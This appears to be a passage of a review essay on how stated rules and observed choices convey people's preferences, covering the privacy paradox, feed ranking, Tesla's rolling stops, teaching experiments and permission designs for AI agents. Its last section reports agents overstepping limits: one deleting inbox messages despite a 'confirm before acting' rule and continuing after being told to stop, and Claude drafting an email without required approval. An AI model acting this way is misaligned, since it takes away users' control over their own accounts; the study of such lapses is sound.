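### The privacy paradox

Researchers have debated the gap between words and conduct most in the case of privacy. People often say that they value their privacy highly but give away personal data for very little, a pattern called the privacy paradox. In *Unwillingness to Pay for Privacy* (2012), Beresford, Kübler and Preibusch let people buy a DVD from one of two online shops. The shops were identical except that one required more sensitive personal data. When that shop was one euro cheaper, almost all the buyers chose it. When the prices were the same, people bought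 from the two shops equally often.

Solove (2021) argues in *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* that people's behavior doesn't contradict their stated concern for privacy. The behavior in studies of the paradox is a decision about the risk of disclosing particular data in a particular context, while the attitudes are general. A buyer who tells a DVD shop her date of birth has judged that this shop is unlikely to harm her with it, and she can make that judgment while valuing her privacy highly. Solove therefore rejects both the view that behavior reveals how little people really care about privacy and the view that biases and manipulative design distort the behavior.

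This is a strong objection to studies that compare a general attitude with a single purchase. It applies less to the owner, whose rule and approvals both concern her private messages. But even these may contradict each other less than they seem to, because she may have thought of the door code as hardly private and the rule as a ban on browsing through her conversations.

Solove also denies that people's failure to protect their data shows indifference. Managing one's privacy is a vast and never-ending task, and he argues that more choices to manage will not protect people, even if nothing distorts their behavior. In *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, Cofone (2026) attributes the apparent inconsistency to people's uncertainty about risk, based on an online field experiment. Someone who discloses a fact usually cannot know who will eventually hold it or what they will do with it. The owner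 has the same difficulty when her assistant asks to read a message. Her approval may reflect a guess about the consequences, and if the guess is wrong, her approval is weak evidence of what she would accept if she knew them.

### Two selves and one stream of choices

Temptation raises a different problem, because a tempted person may know what she is doing. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) begins with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that the host will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, a refill would probably have been welcome.

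They turn this into a model of an online platform that sincerely wants to make its users happy but sees only what they do. Suppose a woman is watching short videos. A reflective self decides whether to open the app, and an impulsive self reacts to whatever is on the screen:

1. While her reflective self is interested, each video is worth $\bar v$ to her on average. Watching it also costs her $W$, the value of what she would otherwise be doing.
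2. After each video, her reflective self remains interested with probability $q$. Once it loses interest, further videos are worth nothing to her but still cost $W$ each.
3. Each video appeals to her impulsive self with probability $p$. If it does, she watches the next one automatically. She can leave only after a video that does not.

Kleinberg and colleagues call $p$ the "moreishness" of the content. The average number of videos she watches, $T$, and their average net value to her reflective self, $S$, are

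$$\mathbb E[T]=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad \mathbb E[S]=\frac{\bar v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}$$

In both formulas, the first term covers the videos she wanted to watch and the second covers the ones she watched after she had had enough. If $\mathbb E[S]$ is negative, she does not open the app.

Now compare two apps with $\bar v=3$ and $W=1$. One is like salad and the other like chips:

| | $q$ | $p$ | Videos she wanted | Videos she watched | Net value to her |
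|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 0.75 | 0.5 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Chips | 0.5 | 0.75 | 2 | 5 | 1 |

She watches five videos per visit on either app, but visits to the first are worth seven times as much to her. The platform could not tell the two apart from session lengths, however many sessions it recorded, because exchanging the values of $p$ and $q$ leaves the probability of every session length unchanged.

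A platform that tries to lengthen sessions can therefore harm its users while its data show steady improvement until they quit. If the second app raises $p$ from 0.75 to 0.8, the average visit grows from five videos to six and its value to her falls from 1 to 0. If $p$ rises any further, she stops using the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can change only the moreishness of its content, the setting that maximizes viewing leaves the user with no benefit.

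Other information can distinguish the two apps. The platform could ask users how many videos they had meant to watch, and the answers would average four on one app and two on the other. It could also look at how many people choose to visit, since in the model only the reflective self decides whether to visit. What people do before the temptation arrives is therefore especially informative. Surveys produce far less data than clicks, and Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys mainly to find out when longer sessions are a good sign.

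The model assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the person's actual ones. This is the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann said an observer needs, and people could reasonably dispute it. Someone who resolves on Sunday to watch no videos all week, but enjoys an hour of them on Wednesday, may decide the resolution was silly. The model also assumes that users correctly predict how much a visit will be worth to them, so quitting is probably a less reliable signal in practice than in the model.

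### A feed ranked by clicks and a feed ranked by answers

Social media companies have mostly ranked posts by how likely users are to engage with them. In April 2023, for example, Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for at least two minutes. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested how well Twitter's ranking matched what users said they wanted. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown each person, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one on Twitter.

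The engagement ranking selected tweets that were 0.47 standard deviations angrier than those in the chronological ranking (a standard deviation measures how much the tweets normally varied). The tweets were also more partisan and more hostile toward the reader's political opponents, both by 0.24 standard deviations. After reading them, people felt somewhat worse about their opponents.

Overall, users said they wanted the tweets in the engagement feed slightly more, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they wanted its political tweets less, by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform. Engagement was therefore somewhat useful as a guide, but it was misleading about political tweets, where people responded to things they said they did not want to see.

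Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on the answers. They scored each of a user's roughly 20 tweets 1 for "Yes", 0 for "Indifferent" and −1 for "No", and kept the ten with the highest scores. This feed was bound to do better on stated preferences because the researchers used those preferences to select its tweets, so its effect on other outcomes is more informative. It contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, and less partisan hostility than the engagement feed.

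The drawback was that readers saw fewer tweets from their opponents, which almost entirely explains why the feed was less partisan. The feed also contained less hostility toward the reader's own group, but about as much toward opponents as before. People's feelings about either group did not differ significantly between the two feeds. When asked what they want, many people apparently choose to avoid attacks on their own group but don't object to attacks on others.

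Reflection may not always produce the more generous preference. An earlier study of Facebook, by Agan and colleagues, found that ranking by engagement showed people more posts from their own racial or religious group than ranking by stated preferences did. But Milli and colleagues suggest that favoring one's own political side may be partly deliberate. If so, asking users what they want won't correct the deliberate part, and a designer who dislikes the result needs a reason to change it other than what users want. Milli and colleagues tried one such change, breaking ties between tweets with equal scores in favor of the one less hostile to opponents. This greatly reduced the hostility without showing people more from their own side.

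The simulated feed drew on only about 20 tweets per person, about half of which Twitter had already selected for engagement. Civil tweets from opponents may have been too rare for anyone to choose. Nobody used the feed for a week, so the experiment does not show whether people would have kept using it. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

### Stop signs

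In driving, the law is a third standard, which sets a boundary regardless of what drivers do or say. The law requires a complete stop at a stop sign, even when the road is empty, but many drivers slow down, look, and roll through at walking pace.

Estimates of how many drivers roll through stop signs differ widely. *Stop Sign Compliance* quotes figures that Portland's transportation bureau collected in 2006 and 2007, in which motorists stopped completely 22% of the time. Bicycle Colorado's *Driver Behavior Study Exposes Violations* reports that 44.5% of vehicles did not stop properly, based on cameras at 37 stop signs. According to InsideEVs, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's work on self-driving software, said that only 0.5% of people stop completely. Some of this variation must come from definitions, since a "proper" stop may allow a little movement that a "complete" stop does not. Two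 of the sources also have a stake in the result, since Tesla benefits if rolling looks normal and Bicycle Colorado, a cycling organization, benefits if violations look common. Yet Bicycle Colorado reported the lowest violation rate of the three, with most drivers obeying the sign.

One of the studies in *Stop Sign Compliance* found more violations on some roads when drivers had a clear view of the traffic than when something blocked it. This pattern suggests that many drivers treat the sign as an instruction to make sure the way is clear, and skip the stop when they can already see that it is. A full stop doesn't necessarily show that a driver thinks people ought to stop, since she may have stopped because of a police car. Feest's *Compliance with Legal Regulations* (1968), an observational study in California, distinguishes drivers who have internalized the rule from those who fear punishment.

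Drivers' stated views are stricter than their conduct. AAA, the American motoring organization, reported in 2019 that about 85% of drivers considered running a red light very dangerous, yet nearly a third admitted doing so in the previous month when they could have stopped safely. These figures are for red lights, which people take more seriously than stop signs, and they measure perceived danger, which is not quite the same as what drivers think others ought to do. But they show how much the same people's conduct (the descriptive norm) can differ from their opinions (close to the injunctive norm).

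A program that learned from these drivers would have trouble learning that the law requires a full stop. A single rolling stop would make it reject that rule as a strict constraint, and 78% of the demonstrations in Portland would have included a rolling stop. With a soft constraint, the program would probably learn to slow down a great deal and to stop when somebody is coming, which is how people drive but is illegal.

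### Tesla's rolling stops

Tesla wrote almost exactly this rule into its cars. In October 2020, it gave some users of its "Full Self-Driving" (FSD) software a function called "rolling stop". NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla filed with the US regulator of vehicle safety, lists the conditions. The car could pass an all-way stop without stopping if all of these were true:

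- The driver had enabled the function in the settings.
- The car was approaching an all-way stop.
- It was traveling below 5.6 miles per hour.
- It detected no relevant moving cars near the intersection.
- It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there.
- It had sufficient visibility.
- Every road into the intersection had a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less.

These conditions carefully describe what a considerate driver does, and the first means that the owner had asked for the function. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries from it, but in January 2022, after two meetings with the regulator, the company recalled 53,822 vehicles and disabled the function through a software update. The reason given in the report is that entering such an intersection without stopping may increase the risk of a collision. Claims Journal's *Tesla Recalls Nearly 54,000 Vehicles That May Disobey Stop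 Signs* (2022) reports that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replied that "there were no safety issues" and that the car just slowed to about 2 miles per hour and continued if the view was clear.

The owner's conduct matched her choice in the settings here, but the regulator could overrule both because a stop sign protects other people, such as cyclists. A driver can waive only the limits that exist for her own benefit, such as a reminder to take a break.

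Engineers had specified the rolling stop explicitly, before the cars learned to drive by imitating people. Tesla engineer Dhaval Shroff told Musk that his team took data on how people had driven in complex situations and would "train a computer's neural network to mimic that". Walter Isaacson recounts the conversation in his biography of Musk, in a passage that appears in the forum post *Cars that learn from humans*. Version 12 of the software used such a network to replace most of the more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code.

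When Musk demonstrated the system, the car slowed at one stop sign without halting and drove over the painted line. InsideEVs reports that Tesla had specially trained the system to obey stop signs because regulators insisted. Presumably data on human driving alone would not have taught this, if as few as one driver in 200 stops fully. Even with the stated rule added separately, the car did not fully follow it in this demonstration. Teslarati, also citing Isaacson's book, reports that US officials were studying whether to let self-driving cars imitate human habits such as creeping through stop signs.

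Later investigations concerned more serious violations. In February 2023, Tesla recalled all 362,758 vehicles with the test version of the software. According to Fortune (2023), the problems included going straight from a turn-only lane, failing to stop completely and not always following speed limits. In October 2025, the regulator opened an investigation of about 2.9 million vehicles. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) counts 58 incidents, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. Most involved driving through red lights or into oncoming lanes. According to Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026), the number of reports had risen to about 80 by September 2026, but the investigation was still at its first stage and had not led to a recall.

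The regulator has not blamed these violations on bad habits that the software learned from people, and the pattern does not fit that explanation very well. People rarely run red lights. The Colorado cameras recorded a violation rate of 1.7% for red lights, compared with 44.5% for stop signs. At least some of the Teslas stopped completely at a red light and then drove into the intersection while the light was still red, which people do not commonly do. Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Maryland, which suggests that something about the place caused the software to make errors.

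A newer complaint is more consistent with imitation. In September 2026, a petitioner asked NHTSA to investigate Tesla's driverless taxis for speeding in active school zones. The agency's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists four reported incidents and no crashes. Many people speed near schools, so a car that learned from them might too. NHTSA is still deciding whether to open an investigation, and neither the allegation nor its cause has been established.

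Even a driver who always rolls through stop signs may want her car to stop. She knows how carefully she has looked for traffic, but not how carefully the car has. If the car has FSD that requires her supervision, she is also still legally responsible for obeying traffic law, so she would get the ticket if the car rolled through a stop sign as she does.

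## Experiments that compare telling with showing

Real cases such as rolling stops rarely show whether words or behavior convey a boundary better, because what people say and what they do usually concern slightly different things. Experimenters can avoid this problem by having people convey the same thing both ways, or by randomly assigning each person to one. Two such studies reached opposite results. In 2023, researchers found that people taught rules better by describing them than by demonstrating them. In 2026, others found that AI agents predicted people's choices better from those people's earlier choices than from their written instructions.

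### Teaching a rule by chat or by example

*Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) paired strangers online as teacher and learner in a simple game. The learner steered a figure around a screen with five objects in each corner. Each object was blue or pink, square or triangular, and solid or hollow, which makes eight kinds. Four kinds added a point and four subtracted one, but only the teacher could see which. The learner had 30 seconds to study the screen and 8 seconds to collect objects. The teacher then either sent chat messages or replayed the same level while the learner watched. After ten rounds, the researchers asked the learner what each kind was worth.

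The rules came in three levels of complexity, measured by the length of the shortest logical formula for the rule. For example:

- **Simple:** Pink objects are good and blue ones are bad.
- **Intermediate:** Solid pink objects and hollow blue objects are good, and all others are bad.
- **Complex:** Triangles are good, except solid blue ones. Squares are bad, except solid pink ones.

Among the 208 pairs who finished, learners knew less about the more complex rules whether their partners taught them by chat or by demonstration, but the drop was smaller with chat. The reported coefficients imply that the odds of a correct answer were about 1.2 times as high with chat as with demonstration for simple rules, 2.3 times as high for intermediate rules, and 3.6 times as high for complex ones.

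The researchers also worked out what rule each learner's answers implied. Learners who watched demonstrations tended to infer rules that were too simple, even when the true rule was only of intermediate complexity. The statistical evidence that they did this more than learners who used chat was fairly weak. Some teachers may also have simplified the rule on purpose, since a rough version was enough to earn points.

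An oversimplified rule leaves out the exceptions. Someone who watches a teacher collect mostly triangles may conclude that all triangles are good and all squares are bad. Under the complex rule above, that conclusion is right for six of the eight kinds, and the two it gets wrong are exceptions. In the game, a player lost one point for each mistake. Suppose an owner is happy for her assistant to read all her messages except those from one friend. An assistant that watches her approve nearly every request might conclude that it may read everything. Its predictions would usually be right, but it would cross her boundary whenever it read a message from that friend.

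People's limits for AI agents often seem to depend on several things at once. *PrivacySIM* (2026) summarizes a study by Wu and colleagues in which 203 Americans set permissions for an imaginary assistant. The same person might let it share data such as their location with one app but not another, or for one purpose but not another. Nearly everyone agreed on the answer to only a few requests. If boundaries usually combine several conditions, the game suggests that an owner should describe them, provided she knows what they are and can put them into words.

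### When the teacher lacks the words

In a second experiment, with 284 pairs, Sumers and colleagues hid the objects' colors, shapes and fill from some of the teachers, who could still see where the good and bad objects were. The chat teachers in this group had to write things like "top left the top 2 are negative" instead of describing a rule. One teacher listed the value of every object in every round. Learners in these chat pairs did much worse on intermediate rules. They could still learn simple rules, but they earned fewer points along the way than learners who watched demonstrations.

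Hiding the features made almost no difference to demonstrations. A teacher who collects the good objects doesn't need to know what makes them good, because the learner can see their colors and shapes and look for the pattern.

An earlier experiment had found the same contrast. Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020), in *Show or Tell?*, used a similar game with 164 pairs, in which objects were worth between −10 and 10 points. Circles were good, triangles were worthless and squares were bad, while color determined how good or bad an object was. The researchers also had 111 people play alone, some of whom could see the values directly:

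| Player | Average score |
|---|---|
| Alone, could see the values | 168 |
| Learner, demonstrations from a teacher who could not see colors and shapes | 105 |
| Learner, chat from a teacher who could see them | 100 |
| Learner, demonstrations from a teacher who could see them | 98 |
| Learner, chat from a teacher who could not see them | 59 |
| Alone, could not see the values | 59 |

Chat from a teacher who saw a different screen was no more useful than having no teacher. When the teacher saw the same screen, learners who got chat scored about as well as those who watched demonstrations, but the two groups learned different things. Only these chat learners gave enough weight to the combination of color and shape that marked the best objects, such as pink circles. Those who watched demonstrations learned more reliably that circles in general were good. Chat teachers often named the best objects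 immediately, but mentioned that triangles were worthless only later or not at all.

An owner and her assistant also see different things. She sees conversations with people she knows, while the assistant may receive a list of texts and phone numbers. She knows what she means by "private", but the word may not correspond to anything in that list. An approval at least concerns a particular message that both can identify. Sumers and colleagues suggest first conveying the general idea through demonstrations, then making specific corrections in words.

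### Showing and merely doing

People can behave differently when they know that someone is learning from them. A van driver who only wants to deliver parcels takes the main road. If she wants to teach a newcomer that the short street is closed, she might drive up to it, stop, and turn around. This wastes time but is much stronger evidence of the closure than her usual route.

Mark Ho and colleagues studied this distinction in *Showing versus doing* (2016). They found that teachers choose examples with the learner's knowledge in mind rather than at random, according to *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (Yu, Goodman and Mu, 2023). Yu and colleagues simulated such teaching with neural networks. One network knew the value of various colors and shapes and taught another, which had to pick the best of three objects. Networks that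 selected their demonstrations taught better than networks that sent random ones, and gained little from sending more than two demonstrations.

The people in the two games mostly did not teach like this. In the 2023 study, 75% of the demonstrations earned the highest possible score, so most teachers just played well. In the 2020 study, points from a demonstration did not count, so a teacher could have picked up a bad object to show that it was bad. The researchers looked for such strategies in the demonstrations that scored below the maximum but found no clear ones. Teachers in the 2023 study found demonstrating easy, but their learners found the intermediate rules hard to work out.

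A learner may therefore infer too much from a demonstration. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compared two assumptions a robot could make: that a person is deliberately teaching it, or that she is just pursuing her goal. Milli and Dragan proved that when the robot and the person share an objective, the second assumption is safer if the robot may be mistaken about which she is doing. Their experiments with human data also supported this. When the owner approves a request to look up a door code, she probably just wants to get through the door, so her assistant shouldn't suppose that she chose this case to teach it that her messages are open.

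### Choosing gambles and describing one's taste for them

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, asked people to convey their own preferences instead of a rule that the experimenters had set. The 267 participants first made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries with stated prizes and probabilities. They then spent at least a minute writing instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. They could look back at their choices while writing, and knew that the agent's decisions might determine their bonus. Finally, they made 13 new choices themselves, without knowing that the researchers would use these to score the agents.

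The researchers gave one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 a participant's first 13 choices and another copy the written instructions. Each copy then predicted the new choices:

| Type of question | Correct, given choices | Correct, given instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (one lottery clearly better, or a large difference in average payment) | 99% | 95% |
| Hard (small differences or many possible prizes) | 69% | 66% |
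| Designed to reveal inconsistencies in attitudes to risk | 70% | 66% |
| All | 74% | 71% |

Without any information about the participant, Claude was right 65% of the time, so the choices added 9 percentage points and the instructions added 6. The 3-point difference is modest but consistent enough that chance is very unlikely to explain it.

Two of the 13 choices were enough for Claude to match the instructions, if both answered hard questions or both answered questions designed to reveal inconsistencies. Two easy questions raised accuracy only to 68%, since nearly everyone answers them the same way. An assistant would similarly learn little about its owner from requests that almost anyone would approve.

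Even when given the 13 choices, Claude mispredicted about a quarter of the new ones. A standard economic model of attitudes to risk, fitted to the same choices, did no better, with 75% accuracy. So Claude was probably using the data reasonably well, and some of the remaining errors may reflect people's inconsistency.

To test whether language itself was the problem, Ellis and Huang had Claude write instructions based on each participant's 13 choices. Given only these instructions, another copy of Claude was right 73% of the time, not significantly different from the 74% it achieved with the choices. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the participants' own. So written instructions could convey nearly all of the useful information, but participants left some of it out. Because Claude was summarizing recorded behavior, though, this result is only weak evidence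 of what people can report without a record of their choices.

### Who benefits from which method

The results differed widely between people. Choices led to better predictions than instructions for 46% of participants, instructions led to better predictions for 28%, and the two did equally well for the rest. The gap between the two was smaller for people who were patient or comfortable with AI, possibly because they were more willing or able to write useful instructions.

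It was larger for people whose choices showed a pattern named after the economist Maurice Allais. Suppose someone prefers a certain 30 dollars to an 80% chance of 40 dollars. She then chooses between a 25% chance of 30 dollars and a 20% chance of 40 dollars. Both chances are a quarter of what they were. Under expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, her first choice means that

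$$u(30)>0.8\,u(40),\quad\text{and therefore}\quad 0.25\,u(30)>0.2\,u(40)$$

where $u$ is the value she places on a prize and winning nothing has a value of zero. She should again prefer the smaller prize, but many people switch.

Ellis and Huang counted up to four such reversals per person, in either direction. Each reversal was associated with a drop in accuracy of 4.1 percentage points for predictions from instructions, but only 2.6 for predictions from choices. The quarter of participants who showed no reversals were about equally predictable from either source. Ellis and Huang suggest that people with more reversals have more complicated preferences, which their choices reflect even if they can't describe them.

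Participants also had to decide whether an agent should use their choices or their instructions. Excluding those for whom the two worked equally well, 56% picked the better one, which is not significantly better than chance. Most picked the one they expected to work better, but their expectations were often wrong. An owner may therefore be a poor judge of whether her assistant should rely on her instructions or her past choices, at least if the aim is to predict what she will choose.

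The results were similar when the researchers replaced Claude with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, but the two models handled conflicts differently. When a participant's choices and instructions led to different predictions and the model received both, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT 49%. Ellis and Huang attribute the difference to training, because Anthropic uses written principles and OpenAI uses human feedback. That explanation is uncertain, since OpenAI also trains models on written rules, as in deliberative alignment, and the study did not vary the training.

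Each question had only two options, so when the prediction based on choices differed from the one based on instructions, exactly one was right. For Claude, the two differed on 25% of questions, and the prediction based on choices was right 3 percentage points more often overall. It was therefore right in about 56% of conflicts, and the one based on instructions in 44%. Claude favored the instructions even though they were the somewhat worse predictor. This is a small mistake if the goal is to guess which lottery someone will pick, but it could be desirable if the instructions limit what the agent may do.

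### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ most in who had to work out the rule. In the game, teachers could see which objects were good, so those who could also see colors and shapes only had to notice the pattern and name it. Learners who watched demonstrations had to find the pattern from a few examples. In the lottery study, participants had to work out their own rule before they could write it down. Claude only had to predict from choices, and it already knew a good deal about how people choose.

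This also explains why complexity favored language in one study and choices in the other. A complicated rule is harder to discover, and the studies differed in who had to discover it. In the game it was mainly the learner, while in the lottery study it was the person writing the instructions. Ben-David and Mandel's students were in the same position as the lottery players. They graded lecturers consistently enough for a neural network to predict their grades, but they described their grading badly.

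In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) asked people which email addresses a website should accept. One participant did not know their own rule, writing that an address should end in ".com" or ".co.uk" and then accepting one ending in ".edu". On average, OpenAI's GPT-4 made slightly worse predictions when given a participant's written rules than when given no information about the participant, although this may have been chance.

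The simulations by Yu and colleagues seem to point the other way. Demonstration worked better in the simplest setting, with three colors and three shapes, and language worked better with four or more of each, which fits the game. But when the teacher network had very little training, students who learned from its demonstrations did no better than chance, while those who learned from its messages still did fairly well. The difference is that a poorly trained network can demonstrate bad choices, whereas a lottery player's choices can't be wrong in this way because Ellis and Huang used her own later choices as the standard.

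Vocabulary also affects how well telling works. Everyone who plays the game has words for pink and triangle, and those words fully define the rule. With lotteries, people used "highest" and "chance" about five times as often as Claude did, while Claude used "expected" and "value" about seven times as often. Someone who asks for "the highest chance of winning" hasn't said how much smaller a prize she would accept in return, which an agent needs to know to choose between lotteries. Boundaries probably also vary in how fully everyday words define them. "Never delete a file" needs no special vocabulary, but "don't share anything sensitive" leaves the agent to decide what counts as sensitive.

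Finally, the studies judged accuracy by different standards. In the game, the standard was the value of each object, which neither player could change. In the lottery study, it was what people chose minutes later on questions designed to resemble the earlier ones. That standard favors behavioral data. If a participant wrote "always take the safe option" and then gambled, her instruction counted as a bad prediction, even if she would have wanted the agent to follow it.

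### Tests that involve limits

Neither study tested prohibitions. A bad object in the game took away a point, which the next good object restored, and the worst an agent in the lottery study could do was win less money. In the terms of constrained decision-making, both studies had rewards but no constraints. Yan's experiment did test limits, since 7 of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond its task, but it compared ways of giving permission rather than ways of teaching an agent a person's preferences.

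The closest comparison involving people's own limits comes from a much older paper, *Understanding and Capturing People's Privacy Preferences in a Friend Finder Application* (Sadeh, 2008). It describes PeopleFinder, which let acquaintances ask where a user was. Users wrote rules about who could see their location and when. They could also review past requests, and a learning program used these reviews to infer what they wanted to allow. For the 12 most active users in three field trials, their own rules were right 79% of the time and the program was right 91% of the time.

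A lack of effort doesn't seem to explain the result. The 19 participants in a laboratory test spent an average of seven minutes writing and revising their rules, but those who spent longer or wrote more rules were only slightly more accurate. The program had the advantage of learning from real requests. Its data were also better evidence than ordinary clicks, because users were judging past requests instead of trying to dismiss a prompt. But the 91% doesn't distinguish between two kinds of mistakes, and revealing someone's location to the wrong person is usually worse than wrongly refusing a friend. Twelve enthusiastic users are also too few to show how the methods would compare for most people.

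Li and colleagues asked people when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, to study a prohibition with exceptions. Some participants wrote a paragraph about their views, while others spent five minutes answering questions from GPT-4. One participant who answered questions accepted stealing to feed a family but not to take revenge on the company that made the bread. GPT-4 predicted people's judgments better from answers to yes-or-no questions than from the paragraphs, but the study had too few participants to establish the difference. If the difference is real, asking about particular cases may help people state exceptions they would otherwise forget.

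People leave out parts of their rules in physical tasks as well. *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (2025) compared the rules people stated for arranging objects with the rules a program inferred from their demonstrations. Participants often described their rules incompletely and used words such as "clustering" inconsistently. The paper attributes the differences between the stated and inferred rules to mistakes people made in stating them. People also made such mistakes when they used a formal language with fixed meanings.

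Recent experiments with language models suggest that observation is a poor way to learn arbitrary rules, and an owner's boundary may look arbitrary to her assistant. *Reading the Room* (2026) tested models on rules that a group enforced even though they served no practical purpose. Members punished violations without explaining which rule had been broken, and models had particular trouble learning these rules. *NormGym* (2026) had agents learn norms from their own violations, other agents' violations and examples of compliance. The stronger models improved quickly during the first 50 steps, then mostly plateaued before their descriptions of the norms were fully correct, even though they kept seeing punishments.

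In both experiments, the researchers knew the norm, and telling it to the agents would have made the task much easier. But an agent that is told a prohibition may not be able to follow it without the right training. *Tell Robot What Not to Do* (2026) tested a robot-control model that had learned only from demonstrations of positive instructions. It succeeded in 92.8% of trials with positive instructions but only 2.6% of those with instructions about what not to do. After the researchers added demonstrations of negative instructions, its success rate on them rose to 88.6%. Another training method, which used only positive demonstrations, reached 88.5%.

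Once a learner does understand prohibitions, a mistaken one can last a long time. In *Language and Experience* (2025), people and a computer model learned video games with or without advice from earlier players. The advice generally helped, reducing the median number of attempts people needed from 4 to 2.25. But in one game, a person and a model were falsely warned that green blocks were dangerous. Neither touched the blocks in the first three rounds, while other players touched them about five times on average and could learn that they were harmless. Similarly, if an assistant obeys "never read my private messages" without asking about it, and the rule is stricter than the user wants, nothing the assistant does will reveal this, and the user will have to notice it herself.

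## Standing rules and case-by-case approvals for AI agents

An assistant with access to email and payments may take dozens of small actions a day. Current products control which of these go ahead in three ways: the user approves each action, a second AI model reviews the actions, or the user sets rules in advance. Approvals record what users do and rules record what they say, so studies of AI agents can show how the two sources compare for learning what an agent may do.

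### Three ways to control an agent

Under case-by-case approval, the agent stops before each action, describes it and waits for the user to press Allow or Deny. In April 2026, 15 of 21 agents in commercial or public use worked this way at least some of the time, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026). The user can judge each action knowing its details, but a single programming task can produce dozens of prompts.

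A reviewer model reads the user's request and the proposed action, then allows the action, blocks it or asks the user to decide. This reduces interruptions, but the user may not know what the model allowed or why. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried out five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between constant prompts and a reviewer model they could hardly inspect or control.

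When users set rules in advance, they typically choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for a kind of action. In Anthropic's Claude chatbot, these settings are "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". Many products combine the three designs, for example by checking the user's rules first and then having a model or the user decide whatever the rules don't settle.

Rules also differ in what enforces them. A program outside the agent can check each action against a rule and block any that break it. But products often let users write rules in ordinary language, and only the agent applies those rules. Wang and colleagues consider this "no better than asking the agent to promise to behave". Yan describes an AI safety researcher who had told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and kept going when she told it to stop.

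An AI agent may act without approval even when a setting requires it. Michael and Roesner selected "Needs approval", but Claude still created an email draft without asking. When they asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their request. Unless a user can block her assistant's access to her private messages, she depends on it to follow her instructions about them.

### What people did with their own rules

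Yan's study compared all three designs. Of the 113 participants, 34 approved every action themselves, 44 had a model review the actions, and 35 set rules. The rule-setters chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Everyone then supervised the same simulated day, in which the assistant sorted an inbox, arranged a ride to the airport and organized a trip. The task required 11 of the assistant's 18 actions. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or announcing publicly that the user was traveling.

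Yan ran the model review beforehand, so everyone in that group got the same model decisions. The model let eight actions run and referred ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. The 54% in the table below is therefore the share of overreach that participants refused after the model referred it to them.

| | Approving each action | Model review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
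| Prompts per person, on average | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Approval rate for overreach that reached a prompt | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Average time spent on prompts and rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Choosing "never" for all four kinds of action would have blocked all seven cases of overreach, but also six of the 11 actions the task called for. Participants instead chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Across the 35 participants, there were 245 cases of overreach. The "never" rules blocked 31 and the "allow" rules allowed 15. Participants received prompts for the other 199 and approved 133 of them.

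So the rules themselves let little overreach through, and nearly all of the gap came from how people answered the prompts. If the rule-setters had approved prompted overreach only as often as the people who reviewed every action, they would have blocked about 61% of all overreach, much the same as that group.

When the assistant asked to read private messages, 12 of the 34 people asked to approve every action allowed it. Of the 35 rule-setters, ten had chosen "never" for private information, two had chosen "allow", and 23 had chosen "ask". Of those 23, 17 then allowed it. This approval rate may be high partly because people who strongly objected had presumably chosen "never" and saw no prompt. But that cannot explain why the assistant read the messages of 19 of the 35 rule-setters (54%), compared with 35% of the people asked to approve every action and 43% of those with model review. With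 groups this small, the difference for a single action could be chance, but the rule-setters had the highest approval rate for all seven actions.

Yan could not determine why. Fatigue from too many prompts is unlikely to be the reason, since the rule-setters saw far fewer than the people who approved everything. The rule-setters may have felt that they had already taken precautions. People in all three groups reported feeling about equally in control.

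Participants probably chose "ask" because each kind of action covered very different cases. Someone might let the assistant message a roommate but not post in public, and a single rule had to cover both. Before the simulated day, participants had answered two example questions about each kind of action. When a participant's two answers differed, the rule was usually "ask" (53 of 66 cases). Even when both answers were "never" or both were "allow", the participant chose the matching rule in only 11 of 22 cases.

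Private information was an exception because the assistant never needed it for the task. A rule of "never" would have blocked two cases of overreach without blocking anything useful, yet most people chose "ask". They could not know this when they set the rule, so keeping the decision open was reasonable. Yan warns, however, that "ask" only looks like a cautious middle option. It stops nothing by itself and moves the decision to a moment when people often say yes. Narrower rules would be one remedy. If someone repeatedly approves messages to the same person, the assistant could propose a rule allowing those messages and continue to ask about messages to anyone else.

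### How far the result goes

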